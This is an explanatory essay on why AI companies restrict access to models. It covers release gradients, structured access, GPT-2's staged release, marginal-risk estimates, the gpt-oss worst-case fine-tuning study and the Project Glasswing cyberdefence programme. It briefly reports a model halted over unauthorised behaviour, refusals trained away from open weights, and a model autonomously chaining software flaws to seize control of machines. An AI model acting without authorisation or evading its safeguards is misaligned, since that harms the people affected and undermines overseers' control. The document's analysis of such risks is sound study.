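# Why AI companies limit access to their models, and the charge that caution serves profit

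## What developers withhold, and the reasons they state

Companies that train large AI models differ widely in whom they let use each model and how much of it they release. On 7 April 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.1, a language model, and released its weights for anyone to download, longform.social reported. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. On the same day the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding flaws in software, and said it did not plan a general release, according to Fortune (2026). About fifty organisations got access, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Amazon Web Services, which offered the model through its cloud, used a list of permitted organisations and contacted them itself,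 according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Developers who restrict a model usually give safety as the reason. Critics suspect that the restrictions protect revenue, build publicity or shut out rivals while the public waits for the benefits. A developer can release one part of a model and withhold another, but both sides often talk as if a model were either open or closed, which hides much of what they disagree about.

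### The parts of a model

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into weights, code and datasets, and describes what each lets an outsider do. The weights matter most, because a researcher who has them can run the model on other machines, retrain it for a new language or task, examine its inner workings, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Without them, the researcher has to send questions to the developer's servers and study the answers. Even a researcher who has the weights may lack the hardware to use them. GLM-5.1, for example, has 754 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary personal computer to run.

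Training code lets others repeat the training or vary it. Someone with the weights but no training code can still use and adapt the model, but cannot easily find out how different training would have changed it. Missing inference code, which uses the weights to produce answers, is a smaller obstacle because a competent programmer can often write a substitute. Google DeepMind initially published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without code or weights.

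Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for hate speech, private information or low-quality text, rather than guessing what it contains from the model's behaviour. Even developers who release weights may withhold the data. For example, the OSAI Index, a register of openness, lists downloadable weights but no data sources for GLM-4.5, an earlier Z.ai model. This is why such models are called "open-weight", which means only that the weights are available.

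Methods include the model's design, its size and how the company trained it. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers on a hundred points of disclosure, and the average score was 37. They single out OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which leaves out the architecture, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was built. Keeping such details secret has little effect on a customer's daily use, but it denies a shortcut to rivals and to independent scientists who want to know why the model behaves as it does.

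Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer may show users only a summary of these steps, as OpenAI did with its o1 model in 2024. Users then cannot check the steps behind an answer, and competitors cannot use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

A developer can also hold back particular abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable more broadly, with safeguards that block or weaken its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and keeps Mythos for cyberdefenders and life scientists it has vetted. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards made very little difference to ordinary users on that test at least.

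Finally, a company can withhold the whole model. Outsiders then depend on what it chooses to publish, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that published samples can be cherry-picked. For example, the developer of an image generator may show only pictures of animals, leaving outsiders unable to see how the system depicts people. Outsiders also cannot test the company's claims that its model is dangerous.

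### Degrees of release

Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. She arranges the options along a gradient with six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The table follows her levels and adds what a developer can still undo at each one.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
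| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Everything | Nothing is out yet |
| Staged release | More users or larger versions, in steps | The timing of the next step | Future steps only, once weights are out |
| Hosted access | A website or app | Users, filters, monitoring | Yes |
| API access | A connection for their own programs | The same, plus quotas and rules for applications | Yes |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every other part | Licence terms, and who receives the first copies | No |
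| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | Almost nothing | No |

Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other five are levels of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating is usually called trusted access when the developer or a government vets the users. On her scale, Mythos Preview had gated API access and GLM-5.1 was an ungated download.

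Developers can restrict access much more effectively when a model runs on a server than when they distribute its weights. People who receive the weights can pass them on, and the developer may never find out. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to release the model's weights after offering a hosted version, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened.

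The most consequential step is therefore the one from API access to download, after which a developer can no longer withdraw the model. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, according to the same report, it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.1, because other people have copies on their own machines. Even after a developer withdraws API access, users keep the answers they have already received, including any software flaws they found and any text they saved for distillation.

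In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing its weights, published conditions for opening the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that DeepSeek set these conditions because safeguards on a company's servers are not included in a downloaded file. Before opening a model's weights, it therefore planned to test the model without those safeguards for cyberattack, chemical and biological danger, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek could release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model after routine evaluation. A model that matched or passed that one needed further analysis against fixed red lines. A model that matched the world's leading models in any of the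 four areas had to stay closed unless the analysis showed a documented margin of safety. By 4 December the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the company holds to it.

### Structured access

The theory behind API access comes largely from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane observes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who separates the two can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

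Limiting access to a model takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as a filter on the model's answers, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building a copy. Use controls are of little use without them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

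Shevlane's main example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam), and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor customers, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI first shared only smaller versions of that model, which were worse at nearly everything, including harmless work, and which users could freely modify. He calls this selective disclosure, and he thinks it suits dual-use technology badly because people either know too little to use the technology or know enough to use it for anything.

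Shevlane considers the objection that his proposal, structured access, gives power to companies with a commercial interest in selling access. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a free download lets people use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. That seems right, but he is defending a version of structured access with outside oversight, and OpenAI wrote and enforced the rules for GPT-3 itself.

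### Six kinds of stated reason

The reasons that developers give for all this fall into six kinds.

| Stated reason | A case |
|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-6 Cyber: OpenAI offers it only to security customers it has vetted |
| Time for defenders | Claude Mythos Preview: selected organisations search their software for flaws first |
| Unready safeguards or unreliable conduct | GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI halted the rollout over unauthorised behaviour |
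| Competition and copying | GPT-4: OpenAI published no details of its design or training data |
| Cost of serving | GPT-4.5: OpenAI, short of chips, gave it first to its top-paying subscribers |
| Legal or government order | Claude Fable 5: Anthropic took it offline under a US directive |

One reason developers give for limiting access is that people could misuse the model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit software flaws, "Critical" on its own scale of cyber risk, and pointed to growing attempts to use such models for harm, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Another reason is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon whatever it did, and wanted defenders to have them before attackers did.

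OpenAI's concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour. Its researchers raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Vetting customers does little to reduce this risk, because an unreliable model can misbehave even when the customer is honest.

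Companies also state commercial reasons, though these get less publicity. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers often call details of the kind missing from the GPT-4 report proprietary, or argue that disclosure would weaken their market position and endanger society. Developers can have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding the same information. Solaiman, for example, lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as grounds for withholding training code. Cost is a simpler reason to limit access. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the model was huge and expensive and that the company had run out of the chips it needed to serve everyone at once.

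Developers often give several reasons for a single restriction. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and said the administration had requested the limit. It also said that Sol did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a phased release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

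The differences between these reasons matter because each implies a different end to the restriction. A head start for defenders should end once they have had time to fix what they found. A restriction caused by a chip shortage should end when the chips arrive, and one ordered by a government ends when the government lifts the order. Secrecy for the sake of competition may never end. If a company keeps a restriction after its stated reason has lapsed, critics have more than suspicion to go on.

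### Three separate questions

People arguing about restricted models often conflate three questions: whether the stated reason is true, whether it is the company's real motive, and whether the restriction does good. The answers can differ, since a company can cite a real danger as a pretext or be sincere but wrong. Each question also needs different evidence. Outside testers can check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. Motive is harder to establish, and the best evidence is probably internal documents or what a company does when safety and revenue conflict. Judging the effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a wider release.

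Microsoft researchers built the chatbot DialoGPT in 2019 and released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried that its output was often "unethical, biased or offensive". Shevlane, who describes the case, does not dispute their description of the output, and they had no obvious commercial motive, since they gave the model itself away. But the restriction achieved very little. Some users could not get any text out of the model, while others found replacement code online and got the full chatbot, including its offensive output.

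On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% at the opening. They were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Critics can point to the share price and defenders to the lost weeks, but neither is enough to establish why the company acted. The rise shows at most that investors did not punish the delay.

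## The argument from misuse, and its first test with GPT-2

A company's motives may stay hidden, but anyone can examine the argument it gives. The argument from misuse has kept much the same shape since February 2019, when OpenAI used it to withhold the language model GPT-2. It has four premises:

1. The model can help people do serious harm.
2. Those people could not do the harm as easily without it.
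3. Restricting the model keeps it from them.
4. The harm prevented is greater than the benefit that everyone else loses.

If all four hold, the developer should restrict the model. The first is the easiest to satisfy, since nearly any useful tool can help someone do harm. A fraudster can use a model to write fluent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, but a search engine or a folder of old phishing emails can help too.

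The argument depends most on its second premise, because the third and fourth achieve little without it. If a fraudster can get equally good help elsewhere, restricting access to this model may prevent no fraud, and then nothing offsets the benefit that other people lose.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the second premise a more exact form. They ask how much a model adds to the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They call this the marginal risk, and it amounts to a subtraction:

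marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

The comparison holds everything else constant, including rival models, spam filters, laws and the police. The result also depends on whether the alternative to publishing a model's weights is publishing nothing or offering the model through an API. Comparing with an API usually gives a smaller difference, because people can misuse a model on an API too, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API's safeguards work.

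To estimate marginal risk, they ask an analyst to name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found only one that covered every step. They say the other six could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, but do not say those studies were wrong.

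Kapoor and colleagues also work through two cases. They judge the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, which had real victims. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models made this much easier, because someone could adapt a model to a particular victim and pass it on to people with no skill, who could run it on a laptop. By contrast, they judge the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

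That second judgement was made in early 2024, on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at this task. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a sound estimate does not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any danger nobody has thought of.

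### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, on 14 February 2019. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that concerned the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code, and the dataset. It released a technical paper, a version of the model less than a tenth the size, and the code for generating text with it.

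The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
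| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI left intervals between releases so that it could learn something before the next step. Solaiman describes them as time to watch malicious users and study harms, and notes that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. OpenAI shared the larger versions early with four universities and institutes. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its writing.

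Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. In an early study, 72% of one group found its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Kreps and McCain later automated the process and compared model sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's final announcement. OpenAI cited the final gain of only 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. In effect, it was estimating the marginal risk of the full model over its previous release.

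Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. This supports the first premise, that the model could help people do harm. Detection offered only limited protection. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a practical system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Wrongly flagging even 1% of human writing would mean 10,000 false accusations for every million genuine posts.

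OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. OpenAI found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they understood little of the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had found no code for misuse and no clear case of it. It could not see what skilled and well-funded groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

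### Criticism and defence at the time

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own model, Grover, in stages. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that he praised OpenAI's intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

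Critics make the same charge about the restricted models of 2026. The charge is about OpenAI's motive and doesn't refute any of the four premises. But the publicity had a drawback that counts against the policy whatever the motive was. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had led people on the forums to discuss misuse.

A stronger objection to the argument is that others could easily copy the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of a copy in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He assumed that training would take a month on ten rented servers, each with eight GPUs (the chips used for training). That came to about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A patient team could buy eight GPUs and do it in ten months for about $20,000.

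On these figures, the policy restricted the wrong people. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power that already ran disinformation campaigns. Such a government could easily find $100,000, which was beyond the means of small organisations, including some that might have worked on defences. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Researchers also complained that they could not verify OpenAI's results without the model. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who made an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's experiments support him only in part. Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's text best by adapting RoBERTa, a different model that does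 not generate text. To train such a detector, researchers needed samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May, but not its weights.

Howard also gave one of the better defences of the delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn the people affected before publishing the details, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. He guessed that OpenAI had gained at least a couple of months. But he also thought that people could defend themselves only with tools of the same kind, and he said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

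Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, was more certain. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, he worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Fake comments had flooded an American consultation on internet regulation, but people noticed because nearly all of them followed the same format. GPT-2 could write each one differently. Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably appear within months and that governments and large companies could build their own. He still thought the delay would give lawmakers some time, and that researchers should practise such decisions on a model that could do only limited damage.

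Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made a similar case to MIT Technology Review. He said that developers of far more powerful systems would need past examples to learn from, and that OpenAI was creating one. This argument differs from the one about misuse because it could justify the exercise even if GPT-2 was harmless. Its risk is that people who hear a warning about a harmless model may ignore the next one. OpenAI reduced that risk by calling the release an experiment from the start. By November, it was relying more on the value of the exercise than on the danger of the model. It wrote that others had released larger models since August, and that it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a full staged release.

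OpenAI's example influenced some others. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute held back their own larger models. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish a replication in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers. In August OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size, though Cohen had recreated an open version by the end of that month. So the restriction kept the full model from the general public for about six months, but it probably did little to stop anyone with $100,000 and a competent team from building their own.

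### What the absence of harm proves

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this result is hard to interpret. There would be little misuse to find whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

The period after a model's release gives much better evidence of whether it is dangerous than the period before. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in February 2019 an observer thought the full GPT-2 model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. While OpenAI withheld it, the observer would expect little misuse in either case, so a few months without misuse should barely change their mind. From November anyone could download the model. Suppose the observer gives a dangerous model a one in four chance of causing no visible trouble over the next year, and is almost certain that a harmless one would cause none. A year without visible trouble should then move them from even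 odds to about four to one that the model was harmless.

A staged release can produce some of this evidence early. The 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing as the full model and had been public since August. If people were going to flood the internet with text from GPT-2, some of them would probably have started with that version.

Five years later, Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, reviewed the predictions in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that so far it had mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content that people produced to make money, which was not on the list.

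This supports the view that GPT-2 itself was close to harmless but does not prove it, since a government could have used the model without anyone noticing. Detection, the main technical defence, was still inadequate when the delay ended, which weakens another possible objection, that the delay gave the world time to prepare.

Clark criticises OpenAI's reasoning as well as its forecast. For example, the company had run an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, so outsiders had little reason to trust its prediction about impersonation. He suspects that the slow release led more people to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, both deliberately generous figures, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets so cheap so quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a lower figure of around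 $20. Falling costs are a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but a much weaker one to delaying its release by nine months.

Clark noticed that large-scale misuse followed simple interfaces such as ChatGPT more than it followed technical advances, because few abusers had the skills of an AI company. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a public service for generating text could let unskilled people do damage. This complicates the idea of marginal risk. The words "as easily" in the second premise matter because a model can add nothing to what experts can do and still add a lot to what everyone else can do. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came with a simple interface, though the company monitored it.

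The February 2019 decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 looks defensible as a short precaution under uncertainty, since the public had smaller versions in the meantime and waited nine months for the largest. But the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release has held up badly.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 for download, so it could not have recalled the model if the forecasts had come true. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues point out that people could go on using the image models that have produced fake sexual pictures, even if every future image model had perfect safeguards.

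A developer that offers a model through an API can release it, see how people abuse it and then tighten the rules. If it publishes the weights instead, it has to discover the dangers beforehand, including those that appear only later, when someone invents a better training method or connects the model to a new tool. A developer that is unsure has a good reason to delay publishing the weights, because it can't take them back afterward.

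Safeguards are also much weaker in a downloaded model, because the filters on the developer's servers no longer apply and anyone with some skill can train away the refusals. This retraining can leave the model's other abilities intact, so how often an open model refuses dangerous requests in a test is a poor guide to what a determined person could do with it.

Permanence has benefits too. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patients' data private, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model.

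### OpenAI's open-weight release of 2025

Six years after GPT-2, OpenAI again faced the choice of whether to release a model's weights. Early in 2025 Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this issue, as Willison (2025) recorded. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model that June. Altman postponed it once because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025).

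On 11 July he postponed it again, this time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post that Gizmodo (2025) quoted. He gave no new date. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, and that it was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

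The company also published a study estimating the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger version to refuse almost nothing, then made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

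They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" risk in both areas, and with the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained model did worse than o3 overall. It was slightly ahead of the open-weight models on some biology tests and about level on others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release it.

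This is much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, and it addresses Clark's complaint about predictions made without experiments. The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. But the tests were only proxies for real attacks, and OpenAI was judging its own product. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run separate tests, in which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and a few points higher than DeepSeek's model.

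Comparing each new model to the best open one is a flawed way to judge risk, especially if every developer does it. Each can release a model slightly more capable than the last and truthfully report a small marginal risk, while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed limit prevents this, which is why the comparison with o3 and the "High" threshold also mattered.

### How far open models trail

If downloadable models are nearly as good as the closed ones, restricting a closed model prevents much less harm. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines results from many tests, and noted that it was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate of theirs was three months.

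For misuse, dangerous abilities matter more than general ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that open models are also cheap to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

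*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by taking an open model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between them. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag shows how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, and they may take more or less time to reach the next level.

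Still, the figures give a rough idea of what a restriction can achieve. Suppose that releasing a closed model freely would cause some extra harm each month, and that an equally capable open model will appear in four months. The restriction can then prevent about four months of that harm. After that, anyone the developer turned away can download the open model, whose safeguards will not stop them for long.

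So the second premise is plausible for the newest closed models and weak for most that are more than about seven months old. A delay of a few months can matter a great deal if the possible harm is severe, and even more if somebody uses the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would exploit. But a developer that still cites misuse as its reason for withholding a model a year later should be able to explain why nothing comparable is available, or give another reason.

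The lag also depends on companies' choices. It exists partly because the leading developers keep their weights private, and it would vanish if they published them. It could grow if the main open-weight developers adopted rules like those DeepSeek briefly published in December 2026 and kept their most dangerous models closed. A restriction on a closed model could then keep dangerous abilities out of reach for much longer than four months.

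## Giving defenders a head start

A developer can delay public access to a dangerous ability and share it first with selected defenders, so they can repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Anthropic calls this "a head start" in *Claude Project Glasswing*, its introduction to the programme through which it shared Claude Mythos Preview.

A developer that gives defenders a head start expects rivals to gain the same ability, which is why the defenders need to hurry. Withholding a model to prevent misuse works only while the ability stays rare, so a developer that relies on it assumes rivals won't catch up.

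The benefit can also outlast the restriction. Suppose a model can find 12,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. If the developer withholds its model from everyone, all 12,000 flaws will still be there when the attackers start looking. If defenders use the model and repair 1,000 flaws a month, only 6,000 will be left. But finding flaws faster would not reduce that number unless defenders could also repair them faster.

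Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Jeremy Howard cited this custom of delayed disclosure when he defended the delay of GPT-2. Giving defenders early access to a tool that finds flaws applies the same custom to the tool itself.

For this to work, five things must hold:

1. The model is much better at finding and exploiting flaws than the tools attackers already have.
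2. The organisations that get it are those whose repairs protect the most people.
3. They can repair flaws roughly as fast as they find them.
4. Attackers do not get hold of the model in the meantime.
5. No rival releases an equally capable model before the defenders have made much progress.

### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

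Anthropic described three examples that the software's makers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

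Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason about it. Every large developer is trying to improve its models at coding, which makes the prediction that these skills will spread more plausible.

The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and some had been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Participants were to search their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

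Anthropic offered the defenders up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if access must be limited, because one fix from Microsoft protects everyone who installs it.

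### How capable the model was

The best outside evidence comes from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran within days of the announcement. In one set, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

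The Institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on general sale and averaged 16 steps, half the total.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. The Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it did not know whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos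 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version later completed both simulations.

These tests measured attacks, but Project Glasswing depended mainly on finding flaws in code. Anthropic published figures for this on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

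Some people outside the company were less impressed. Tom's Hardware noted that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly and perhaps less well. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, was unsure how much of the danger was real and how much was marketing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). He still thought that defenders had less time than before.

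Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by effort alone. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws seems to have been real, and its lead over public models was probably wider at this task than in the Institute's simulated attacks.

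### Repairing what the model found

Within about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, put the repair rate at roughly 6%.

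That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was. Most of the usual 90 days remained, and Anthropic thought it was missing some repairs that maintainers had made but not announced. But it also acknowledged a shortage of people to make the repairs. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

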